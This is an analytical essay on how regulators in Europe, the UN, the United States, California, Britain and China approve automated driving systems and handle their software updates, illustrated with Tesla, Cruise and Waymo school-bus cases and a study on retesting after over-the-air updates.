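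American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which yet covers how well an automated system drives. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), manufacturers under Europe's type approval system face most of their risk before sale, when an authority examines their test records, while American manufacturers face most of it afterwards, when the regulator searches reports of what went wrong.

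American regulators approve a new car's emissions before it is sold, but not its self-driving system. The same work points out that nobody may sell a new vehicle without an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs tests to confirm the maker's figures. The country's reliance on self-certification for safety is a policy choice that Congress could change.

Under the SELF DRIVE bill, makers would have to write safety cases but would still not need anyone's approval. The UN text would be hard to turn into a US safety standard, because federal law requires such standards to be objective and a safety case calls for judgement. Lawyers at Sidley think the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations, though it may influence what American officials regard as good evidence.

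The United States requires the least before sale, yet its law is the best suited to a repeatable driving test. NHTSA's plan to assess "behavioral competencies" with objective tests follows from that law, but manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles.

States set some requirements of their own. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to deploy its cars. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. These permits resemble the graduated licence that Sivak and Schoettle discussed, but a company moves to the next stage by presenting its own evidence, not by passing a state driving exam.

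| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Does the authority run tests? | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | National approval authority | Audit, safety case and the maker's tests | It can run confirmatory tests | No number |
| European Union | National approval authority | Audit, safety argument and the maker's tests | Yes, it runs or witnesses a minimum set | Yes, for some scenarios |
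| China (from July 2027) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Safety case and the maker's tests | Conformity tests are part of the assessment | Prescribed tests, plus a general human standard |
| Britain | Secretary of State | Awaiting detailed rules | Awaiting detailed rules | A general human standard |
| United States, federal | The maker | The maker's own certification | Only after certification | None for automated driving |
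| California | Two state agencies | The company's application and testing | No common driving exam | No |

### Why regulators avoid a fixed test

The Commission's main reason is that automated driving systems are too complex for tests to cover. The maker therefore has to show by other means that the vehicle stays under control in every condition the authority does not test. Neurohr and colleagues describe the same problem of unlisted dangers, which a longer list of scenarios would not solve.

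Self-driving systems also differ in purpose. A valet parking system and a lorry that runs between two depots share very few situations, so a test that suited both would be too easy to be very useful. The European rules therefore leave out any scenario outside a system's domain. The UN also had to write rules for countries with quite different approval systems, and Sidley notes that a single performance figure would have left those countries less room to adapt.

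These are good reasons not to rely on a test alone, but they don't justify doing without one. The Commission writes that the maker's documents are needed to "supplement" the performance requirements and tests, and it kept both. A safety case can cover dangers that no examiner has staged, and a test can catch a system that fails in practice despite persuasive paperwork.

### What car makers and consumers want

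The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most new cars sold in America, supported the UN's draft global text but raised several objections. Its main complaint is that nobody can measure a "competent and careful human driver". The draft does not define this baseline or explain how a maker would show that its system is equivalent. Waymo's model of an attentive driver suggests that measurement may be possible, but it covers only how a person responds to a conflict.

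The Alliance also objects to the rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions, because dirt can block a sensor, other people do unpredictable things, and a car cannot stop instantly. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. That would be fairer to manufacturers, but it would replace a clear rule with another that depends on judgement, and the Alliance complains about such rules elsewhere.

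The Alliance's third objection is that the draft regulates how companies work, down to the qualifications of the people who run simulations, whereas American standards regulate how vehicles perform. It argues that good processes do not guarantee a safe car and that a maker can never know it has tested enough. It wants objective measures for particular scenarios, with criteria for passing.

This is close to asking for a driving test. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA might use its New Car Assessment Program for a "threshold assessment", which other countries might one day recognise. But it doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge a system across the full range of real situations, and it wants manufacturers to keep certifying their own vehicles.

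Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, agrees that the comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, but disagrees about who should assess safety cases. If NHTSA adopts them, it wants the agency or independent experts to assess them, because otherwise the maker alone would decide whether its system was safe enough. It also insists that a safety case should not exempt a maker from existing or future standards.

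In a December 2024 survey by the organisation, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles and another 20 per cent somewhat supported it. The test would check that a vehicle detects and responds to people, other vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. The survey did not measure whether such a test would prevent crashes.

Consumer Reports has the stronger position on checking safety cases. A reviewer's opinion of a safety case is subjective, as the Alliance says, but so is the opinion of the company that wrote it, and the company has more to gain from a favourable opinion. Tests that outsiders can repeat would address both complaints, at least for the scenarios they cover.

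### An experiment on the road

In November 2026 a critic named Eriksson argued that European approval moves the experiment onto the road without settling whether a system is safe. Much in the regulation supports this criticism. A maker that replaces the Commission's parameters with its own has to justify them with data from vehicles in service, which it may not have until after approval. No one can confirm that a system meets the suggested death rate until a fleet has driven for years.

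Before approving a system, the authority inspects the design, simulates faults and watches the car avoid pedestrians and vehicles that cut in. The limit of 1,500 new vehicles a year for each type, which still applies outside valet parking, also restricts how many people an undiscovered fault could hurt. However, it takes longer to learn from a small fleet how often rare crashes happen.

Eriksson's objection would also apply to a compulsory driving test. Until researchers can compare systems' test scores with their crash rates, a government that licensed cars by examination would be finding out on public roads whether its pass mark was right. But every system would at least have taken the same test, which neither Regulation 185 nor the present European rules ensure.

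## What happens to an approval when the software changes?

An authority approves a driving system as it is at the time, but the maker may replace the software two weeks later. In most countries, the maker first judges whether the change affects the approval. The rules differ mainly in whether the maker then needs permission.

Suppose an approved robotaxi waits for a 6-second gap in oncoming traffic before turning left. Passengers complain and drivers behind lose patience, so the maker retrains the model that decides when to turn, and the new version accepts a gap of 4.5 seconds. If oncoming traffic is moving at 50 km/h, the nearest car is now about 63 metres away when the robotaxi starts to turn, instead of 83. The sensors, streets and list of features have not changed. In the maker's simulator, other cars run into the back of the new version less often, so the maker believes it has improved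 the car, and it may be right.

### The maker's own screening

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates under the UN's type-approval system. It requires a maker to have a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates, but it contains no driving test. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.

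The European Union has made this requirement part of its type approval. The European Commission explains in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) that cars need regular updates, and that an update may affect other approved systems in the same vehicle. The requirement began in July 2022 with new types whose makers change approved characteristics after registration, and reached all new complete vehicles in July 2026. Vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van converted into a minibus, have until July 2029.

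Before each update, the maker has to work out which vehicles will receive it, whether it is compatible with them, and which other systems depend on the software it replaces. What happens to the approval depends on whether the update changes any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority relied on when approving it, and whether it adds, changes or switches on functions that were absent at the time of approval. To answer the second question, the maker has to consider whether the update makes its documents out of date and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.

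In the left-turn example, the maker could answer the first question with a fairly clear no, since it has changed neither the hardware nor the operational design domain. The second question is harder. The application form under the European Commission's regulation on automated driving has entries for the system's basic performance, including planning, and for the acceptance criteria and the maker's validation. If the maker wrote "6 seconds" under planning, that entry is now wrong, but if it wrote that the car gives way to oncoming traffic as the law requires, nothing on the form has changed. A vaguer original description leaves the maker less to report later, so an authority has good reason to insist on figures at the start.

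The old test result also seems no longer to cover how the car behaves at junctions. The authority saw the car handle a junction when it waited for longer gaps than it does now. The car might well pass the same test again, but nobody outside the company has seen it do so.

Even for an update it considers minor, the maker has to record the update's purpose, the approved systems it affects, how the maker checked it, and whether the maker sought approval. A maker that wrongly treats a change as minor therefore leaves evidence of its reasoning, but that evidence is useful only if someone reads it.

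The general rules on approvals, in both EU law and the 1958 agreement that underlies UN approvals, require a manufacturer to tell the authority without delay about any change to the details recorded in the approval file. The Dutch approval authority's page *Change type approval or data* likewise asks companies to contact the authority, RDW, as soon as possible if they want to expand or change an approval. An update that leaves every recorded detail accurate does not appear to trigger this duty, even if the car drives very differently afterwards.

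### A number that the maker defines

The software identification number is meant to let an inspector check whether a car has the software that the authority approved. It is called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software covered by Regulation 171 on driver assistance has an R171SWIN. A car can have several RXSWINs, for instance one for braking and another for steering.

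The drafters first thought of the RXSWIN as a "software type approval number". GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft contribution to integrate RXSWIN in UN Regulations with track changes* (2017) records the change to "identification number", which is more accurate because the authority does not issue the number. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, leaves the manufacturer to define the number, as do the EU's rules on automated driving.

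Regulation 156 requires that an inspector be able to read the number electronically through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the maker does not store the number on the car, it must give the authority a list linking software versions to approvals and update that list with every new version. For each number, the maker keeps a register of all the software it covers, before and after every update. The register must identify each version and include what the regulation calls "integrity validation data". Glama's *UN R156*, a copy of the text, gives checksums and hash values as examples. These are short codes calculated from the software, and altering the software almost always changes them.

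The identification number is less informative than it may appear, because the maker has to change it only if a modification leads to an extension of the approval or to a new one. If the robotaxi company decides that its new left turn is a minor change, the number stays the same, and two cars with identical numbers will wait for different gaps in traffic. Since the number depends on the maker's judgement about which changes are significant, an inspector cannot use it to check that judgement and would need the register and the checksums.

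The UN is tightening these rules. Under the original Regulation 156, a car needed such a number only if the regulation for the system concerned called for one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) lists a proposed revision from August 2025 that would make the number mandatory for updates after registration. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add matching clauses to 13 regulations, which cover systems from brakes to automated lane keeping.

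The most useful new clause, in a model text that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, would require the maker to give the body running the original test enough information to identify all the hardware and software that influence performance. The testing body would append this information to the test report. Anyone could then establish which software the examiners tested, even if later updates left the identification number unchanged.

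The plan is not yet law. In September 2026 the UN working group on automated vehicles asked for a set of changes to be resubmitted as an official document at its next session. One version, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, would drop the requirement that approvals for automated lane keeping and driver assistance comply with the revised Regulation 156. In May, the software update specialists had also not yet decided how to number approvals for updates or how far the identification numbers should apply to separate components.

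### Revision, extension or a new approval

After the maker reports a change, the authority chooses among three procedures, which are much the same in EU law and under the 1958 agreement. It can issue a revision, which corrects the file without repeating any tests. It grants an extension if further inspections or tests are necessary or if information on the certificate has changed. If the change is too extensive for either, the maker has to apply for a new approval.

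Applied to the robotaxi, the procedures would probably work out like this.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| New colours on the passenger screen | No report to the authority |
| A fuller description of the planning software, with the same behaviour | Revision |
| The retrained left turn, with the junction tests repeated | Extension |
| Different sensors and a driving system rebuilt around them | New approval |

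Whether changed software needs an extension or a new approval depends on whether the system still counts as the same type. For both the European Commission and UNECE, that depends partly on whether its design is still essentially the same. Retraining a model usually keeps its structure and changes only its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so a maker would say that the design is the same. But Koopman and Wagner's point that training pictures in effect become the specification suggests the opposite, because new training data would then amount to a new specification. An authority could defend either reading of the definitions.

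Only the authority that granted an approval can amend it, and the other countries that apply the regulation then accept the amended version. That authority's judgment of what counts as a minor change therefore applies in all of them. A company that expects to submit dozens of updates has even more reason to seek out a lenient authority.

The general procedure for amendments will also apply to Regulation 185. The regulation's drafters disagreed about how much to add on software updates. In October 2025 Britain submitted draft provisions on software updates, and a related proposal was to delete a paragraph on validating them. The workshops that prepared the regulation's guidance later proposed no changes to its administrative provisions.

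A more practical difficulty arises when a model goes out of production. Type approval developed for new cars, and an approval traditionally mattered much less once the last car had left the factory. A robotaxi, however, may receive updates for years after that. GlobalAutoRegs notes that Regulation 185 has rules for this period. Makers may apply for new approvals that separate the software for registered cars from the software for new ones. They might do this when older cars cannot match stricter requirements or a new sensor introduced at the factory. Under the proposal for the other 13 regulations, production would not count as definitively ended while the maker was still obtaining extensions for updates to registered cars.

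### Release first in the United States

An American maker can send the new left-turn software to its whole fleet without telling the federal government. It must be satisfied that the cars still meet federal standards, but none of those standards covers how a car turns across traffic. If the maker later decides that the software has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix every affected car free of charge. The fix is usually another software update, so a recall may not involve bringing any cars back.

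A change similar to the left-turn update has already happened in a driver-assistance system. In October 2020 Tesla gave some customers software that could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody else near the junction, although every state legally requires drivers to stop. After NHTSA raised the matter with Tesla in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature. It said it knew of no related crashes. A type-approval authority that had asked about behaviour at junctions would probably have blocked the feature before its release, but under the American system it was on the road for more than a year.

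Another Tesla recall is better evidence for the American approach. In October 2021, a new version of the same software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew it within about a day and sent out a corrected version. By the time it recalled the 11,704 affected cars, most had been repaired. If each release had needed approval, an examiner might have caught the fault, but the corrected version would also have been delayed until it was approved.

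A maker can also be wrong about whether a fix works. The Austin school district reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses five more times after the company said it had updated the software to solve the problem. The evidence came from cameras on the buses. No federal official had checked the new version before Waymo installed it, because no rule requires it.

The SELF DRIVE draft would have changed the position only slightly, by letting NHTSA ask for the new version's safety case after an update.

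### How California suspended Cruise

California ties a company's deployment permit to the operating conditions in its application. The company must get the permit amended before it adds a new area or type of road. A retrained model that drives on the same streets does not by itself change those conditions, so the company can usually release it without asking for approval. The state controls what such software does mainly through its power to restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

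It used that power against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but the software had wrongly classified this one as a side impact and did not register that a person was under the car.

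On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a safety driver, with immediate effect. Its two main grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not told the officials about the dragging.

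Neither ground involved a failed test or an unreported update. The department set no date for restoring the permits and still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Under a purely technical rule, that change might have been enough to get the permits back. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

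The episode is a good argument for letting an authority act at once against a whole fleet, because every Cruise car had the same software. It also suggests that an authority that relies on makers to describe their own software must be able to punish them for misleading it. A company that conceals a serious crash can hardly be trusted to decide which of its updates are minor.

### Britain's flexible powers and China's prior approval

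Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for each authorised vehicle, including for ensuring that it continues to satisfy the legal test for self-driving. The company therefore keeps this duty after an update, even one that changes the software completely. The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

The power to vary an authorisation may prove the most useful of these. If the retrained robotaxi began to cause near misses, the government could exclude busy junctions from its authorisation while engineers investigated, and let the rest of the service continue. Ministers have not yet decided when a company would have to report an update in advance.

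In 2021 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology barred makers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. Under a filing system introduced in 2022, makers must file ordinary updates before sending them out. They must also supply evidence of compliance if an update affects regulated matters such as safety or emissions, and get the ministry's approval if it affects a driving system at Level 3 or above. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened the supervision of updates, including those for driver assistance. Since January 2026 new vehicle types have also had to meet GB 44496-2024, a mandatory standard on software updates that resembles Regulation 156.

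As these rules are worded, the new left turn needs approval in China if the car drives itself, whether or not the maker thinks the change is important. If the maker sold the same behaviour as Level 2 assistance, it would instead file the update and add evidence where necessary. The approval rule is much easier to apply than one that depends on whether a change is significant, but urgent corrections may also have to wait for the ministry's approval.

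| Regime | Who judges the left turn first? | Permission before release? | Main remedy if it proves unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and EU type approval | The maker, under audited procedures | If it affects the approval | Correction, recall or withdrawal of the approval |
| United States, federal | The maker | No | Recall |
| California | The company | If it changes the permitted conditions | Restriction, suspension or loss of the permit |
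| Britain | Awaiting detailed rules | Awaiting detailed rules | Varied, suspended or withdrawn authorisation |
| China, Level 3 and above | The ministry | Yes | Recall |

### Who should decide that a change is significant?

Makers have a reasonable claim to judge an update first, because they know what they changed and they release updates often. A company that updates its software every two weeks would send an authority 26 files a year. If each review took a month, the next version would always be ready before the authority had finished with the last one.

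The company also has a reason to call a change minor, because calling it significant brings delay and perhaps a fee. An auditor can look for this bias in the records, but the audit comes long after vehicles on the road have started running the update.

Small changes can also add up. If the maker shortened the gap by a tenth of a second in each of the year's 26 updates, it could defend each update as minor. But by the end of the year the car would be turning into gaps of 3.4 seconds, a much bigger change than the single retraining that seemed to call for an extension. This would not happen if the maker had to compare each version with the one the authority last assessed, instead of the one before it.

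London and Danks's rule that a regulator should re-evaluate a vehicle after any change would solve both problems, but taken literally it would require re-evaluation after a change to the colours on the passenger screen. A threshold based on behaviour seems more workable. For example, a maker might have to report an update if the average gap had moved by more than half a second since the last assessment. But somebody has to choose which behaviours to measure, and a change in any other behaviour would go unreported.

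Authorities also disagree with makers about who should do the auditing. A proposal before the UN working group would have the same authority certify a maker's management systems and approve its vehicles. Three industry associations objected in September 2026 that this would lead to double or triple approvals of the same management system, and suggested letting authorities agree among themselves on the use of certificates. The proposal would mean more paperwork for a company with approvals from several countries, but it looks worthwhile because an authority that sees both the procedures and the cars is more likely to notice if a maker calls every software change minor.

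The question is more complicated when one company supplies the driving system for several carmakers. EU law already allows an authority to approve a system or a "separate technical unit" as well as a whole vehicle (EUR-Lex, 2024). In October, Britain and its approval agency suggested that the UN consider separate approval for automated driving systems. A supplier could then have its system assessed once rather than for each car. The British paper also lists drawbacks, including that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility might become unclear. Both would matter after an update. For example, the carmaker might not know enough about the updated software to judge whether its car had changed.

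### Auditing the process instead of the model

The Netherlands put forward a more radical idea on 22 October 2026, in a presentation for the UN group on artificial intelligence in vehicles. Each maker would have an AI management system alongside the systems it already needs for safety, cyber security and software updates. It would cover how the maker handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes, and monitors vehicles on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulating these processes would avoid the need for separate AI test procedures for each product and re-approval when a maker updates a model.

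Under this scheme, an auditor would check that the robotaxi company had and followed a procedure for noticing that its car now turned into shorter gaps. Nobody outside the company would decide whether a 4.5-second gap was long enough.

The proposal would let makers correct faults quickly, and an auditor who examined how a company prepares all of its updates might learn more than an official who approved them one at a time. It would also end the argument about thresholds, since no update to a model would need a new approval. But, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said in objecting to the UN's draft rules, good processes do not guarantee a safe car. Waymo has a large safety organisation and presumably followed its procedures when it updated how its software handles school buses. An audit of those procedures would not have revealed that the cars were still passing the buses.

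The Dutch paper is a presentation, so it is not binding. The group that received it is working on a reference document about AI in vehicles, which it plans to submit to the UN forum in June 2027.

### When the whole driver is one model

Three weeks earlier, Japan had raised the concern that outsiders can see little of how end-to-end systems, which use a single model for the whole driving task, reach a decision. This limited visibility makes the Dutch idea more attractive to administrators but also riskier. Japan also acknowledged the systems' advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps.

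If a robotaxi's software is built from separate modules, its maker can use checksums to show that it replaced only the module that chooses gaps in traffic. An authority can then concentrate on junctions, although it should still ask how the modules affect one another. If the robotaxi uses a single model, retraining it to turn sooner may alter millions of weights that also affect how it passes a cyclist. Even if the maker meant to change only the left turn, it cannot point to a part of the software that it left untouched.

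Regulation 156's screening questions help little with a retrained model, because the maker can only safely assume that the update could affect every driving function. Either every retraining counts as significant, or the maker has to show from the car's behaviour that nothing else important has changed. Auditing the maker's process would avoid that choice, but evidence about the process is a particularly weak substitute for evidence about the driving when the model's decisions are hard to explain.

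Japan suggested that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need requirements of their own, and only then consider amendments.

The same group has yet to agree on when an update is large enough to matter. "System updates and thresholds" appeared in a list of topics for later work in May 2026, before the forum adopted Regulation 185, and remained in the September version. The group's successor first meets in The Hague on 7 December, and its first draft amendments are due by January 2028. If Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January 2027 as expected, national authorities will have to handle the first updates under it without a common threshold, probably for at least a year.

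## How much must be tested again after an update?

If an update lets a robotaxi turn left through shorter gaps in traffic, its maker could rerun only the junction tests or repeat the whole exam. The first option is quicker, but it would miss any fault the update caused elsewhere.

### How a fix can break something else

Retraining a model on left turns can also change how the car passes cyclists, because both kinds of behaviour depend on the same weights. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens in software that reads medical scans. A model that continues training only on new scans adapts too strongly to them and loses some of what it learned from the old ones, which researchers call "catastrophic forgetting".

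Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but this mainly protects the behaviour those examples cover. If the left-turn training includes plenty of cyclists but no stopped school buses, developers have little reason to assume the car still handles school buses as before.

Running the old and new versions on the same cases will reveal some changes, but not necessarily the reasons for them. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses updates after which a system gives a different output for the same input and even expert users cannot say why. An engineer who finds one changed behaviour but doesn't know the reason for it can't easily work out where to look for others.

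Building the software from separate modules only partly limits the side effects of an update. Modules use each other's results, so changing one can affect the output of an unchanged module and so change how the car behaves.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes classed a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

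### From impact analysis to staged release

Developers usually start looking for side effects with a change-impact analysis. They list each changed component, then trace every part of the system that uses its output and every claim in the safety case that relies on it. For the left turn, the affected items would include the car's speed through the junction, how early it notices pedestrians in the street it is entering, and the claim that it gives way to oncoming motorcycles. Developers use these items to decide which tests to rerun. For Waymo's August release, engineers would have had to trace the new predictions to the feature about blocking buses, and then consider school buses in particular.

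Regression testing comes next. Engineers run the old and new versions through the same cases and compare the results, ideally including the safety margins. If the old version cleared a pedestrian by 2 metres and the new one clears her by 30 centimetres, both pass the test, but the engineers need to explain the smaller margin. They also write new cases for the changed behaviour, because the old tests weren't designed for a car that accepts a 4.5-second gap.

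In a staged release, the maker installs the new version on a small part of the fleet, watches for problems, and then extends it in steps, keeping the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. This limits the number of cars that an unnoticed fault can affect, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault over 51 days, in a fleet of about 3,000 cars. At that rate, a trial on a tenth of the fleet for 12 days would have had about a 75 per cent chance of producing no citations.

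*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) includes retesting after a change in the safety case. The researchers, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, tried the framework on Wayve's end-to-end system. Under the framework, a company that changes its system assesses the effect on safety, performance and legal compliance, runs regression tests, and verifies and validates the system again. It also records which version is in use, updates the safety case and informs the people concerned.

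The framework covers the people, tools, methods, data, measurements and organisation behind each stage of this work. Reviewers also write down possible objections, called "defeaters", which the company must either answer or accept as remaining risks. For the left turn, one defeater might be that retraining has made the car slower to notice cyclists. Writing down objections seems a good way to stop engineers from looking only for evidence that the update worked. But the framework's steps do not specify how much testing is needed, so the company still has to decide how many cases would answer each objection.

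### Five updates and 224 tests

*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retesting engineers could skip. The team simulated two driver-assistance functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, on seven types of vehicle in 22 driving scenarios. This gave 224 useful test cases, which took 59 hours to run. The original software passed them all.

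The researchers then made two updates to the cruise control and three to the lane keeping. Car owners may install some updates and decline others, so a car could have any of three versions of the cruise control and any of four versions of the lane keeping. That makes 11 new combinations in addition to the original pair.

One method reuses the test results from before the update. For each test, engineers record how close the vehicle came to breaking a requirement, such as staying at least 20 metres behind the car ahead. If the smallest gap during the test was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres, and if it was 50 metres, the margin is 30. After the update, the engineers run the tests with the smallest margins first.

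The engineers can also skip tests in a scenario where all seven vehicles had similar margins. They run only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assume its result holds for the others. The last column of the table shows what they missed when they skipped as many tests as the method allows.

| Update | Tests that failed | Tests needed to find a failure, smallest margin first | Tests needed in random order | Failures missed by skipping |
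|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control uses only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Cruise control follows more closely and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 9 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Lane keeping uses only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 4.8 | 18% |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 2.6 | 68% |
| Lane keeping responds less to curves ahead | 7 of 91 | 1 | 13.2 | None |

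On average, Bombarda and colleagues' method needed three tests to find a failure, compared with about five when the tests were run in random order. Another method, which starts with the tests that produced abrupt jumps in the car's signals, needed 1.6. But Bombarda and colleagues' method was better at finding all the failures early, scoring 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for the other method and 0.49 for random order.

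Running the tests in a better order saves no time if the update is sound, because engineers have to run them all to find that out. Skipping tests cut about 4 hours from the 15 needed for a cruise-control update and about 3 hours from the 9.5 needed for lane keeping, but it missed 31 of the 134 failures across the five updates. Skipping fewer tests saved some time on the cruise-control updates without missing any failures.

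The fourth update, which made the lane-keeping system plan less far ahead, is the most worrying for self-driving cars. Ordering and skipping both assume that the same cases will be difficult after an update as before, and that vehicles that behaved alike will continue to. After this update, vehicles that had behaved alike no longer did, and skipping missed 17 of the 25 failures. Retraining a model could easily have the same effect. A stopped school bus was probably an easy case for Waymo's cars before August 2025, so a list ordered by margin might have put it near the end.

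All five updates were designed to weaken the functions, so failures were common and even testing in random order revealed one quickly. A real update is more likely to break just one of the 224 cases, which would take about 112 tests on average to find in random order. The experiment provides little evidence about how much the method would help in that situation.

### When more computers solve the problem

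Running all the tests on all 11 combinations would take 11 × 59 = 649 hours, or 27 days on one computer. The total may be only about 270 hours, because the running times that Bombarda and colleagues report for the two functions add up to 24.5 hours, not 59.

The delay is avoidable because no simulated run depends on the result of another. Eleven computers could finish all 2,464 runs in 59 hours, and 2,464 computers could finish them in about 16 minutes. The maker pays for roughly the same number of computer hours in each case. A company that can afford to train a driving model can afford this, so it has no good reason to skip simulated tests to save time.

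Adding computers does not speed up track tests, tests that need the car's actual control unit, or human review of results. Even with many computers, testing every combination of optional updates can take too long. If owners could accept or decline each of 20 updates, there would be more than a million combinations, and a thousand computers would need about seven years to test them all. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet can avoid this problem by installing the same software on every car. A maker of private cars could require safety updates or refuse to support untested combinations.

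### Do the old miles still count?

Simulated tests are much easier to repeat than road miles. A fleet that drives 3 million miles a week and gets new software every two weeks would drive 6 million miles on each version. It would take 46 versions, or about 21 months, to reach the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation. Whether the newest version meets that threshold depends on how many of the earlier versions' miles a regulator accepts as evidence about it.

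| Policy | Assumption | Miles that count for the newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the old miles | No update has changed the risk | All the miles that the fleet has driven |
| Count none | An old version's record provides no information about a new one | At most 6 million |
| Discount the old miles by 10% at each update | Each update changes the risk a little, by a known amount | At most 60 million |

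Counting the old version's whole driving record toward the new one is convenient for the maker, but it assumes that the new version is at least as safe, which is what the regulator wants to check. Ignoring that record is too strict, because the new version usually has the same sensors and brakes and most of the same code. It would also prevent any version from building up a useful record of serious crashes, and it might discourage makers from correcting faults.

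A regulator could compromise by discounting the old evidence at each update, but the result depends almost entirely on the size of the discount. If the regulator keeps a share *d* each time, the total can never exceed 6/(1 − *d*) million miles. To reach 275 million, *d* would have to be at least 0.978, so each update could remove no more than 2.2 per cent of the old evidence. Fatal crashes are too rare to use for working out the right discount. A company could measure how much the rate of minor crashes or hard braking changes from one version to the next, but the risk of death might change by a different amount.

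A regulator who applies any single discount also treats an update as if it made all driving slightly more uncertain. Waymo's August release introduced a specific fault that caused no collisions, so the fleet's crash record would not have revealed it at any discount.

It would be better to carry evidence over situation by situation. The maker could run both versions on recordings of the old version's drives, keep the old miles only for situations where both make the same decisions, and test the situations where they differ. This comparison might well have flagged the school buses, because the old version would have waited where the new version drove on. It would still miss situations that were not recorded, and because it is an open-loop test, it could not show what would have happened after the new version made a different decision.

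### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo found the fault, released a fix and recalled the software within three months, but its cars went on passing stopped school buses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with new predictions, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus, then passes it, in the first case that Waymo links to the fault |
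| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 1 December | Austin records a violation after the fix is complete |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

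The five violations reported in Austin after Waymo announced its fix do not prove that the fix failed. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted them from 5 November, the date of Waymo's letter, and put the total for the school year at 19. All 19 happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so its letter was premature, and some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

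Later violations are harder to explain away. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reported one on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* listed others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Federal investigators mention another on 14 January. These six would bring Austin's total to 25, though Education Week (2026) put the district's January count at 23. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

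The fix may have corrected its target fault but left other causes of violations in place. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. The National Transportation Safety Board had not determined the cause of the 12 January violation when it published its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but the events it describes do not resemble the August fault. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

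The cars could therefore pass a regression test for the August fault every time and still keep driving past buses. Testing only the software would also miss a remote assistant's mistake, so a retest should include the assistants.

Waymo did try a physical test. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News that some of the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). He lent the company a car park and seven buses of different makes, and it tested two cars with them for four hours, but two or three more violations followed. A short test can easily miss a fault that produced about one citation every four days across the whole fleet, even if the test cars always have a bus in front of them.

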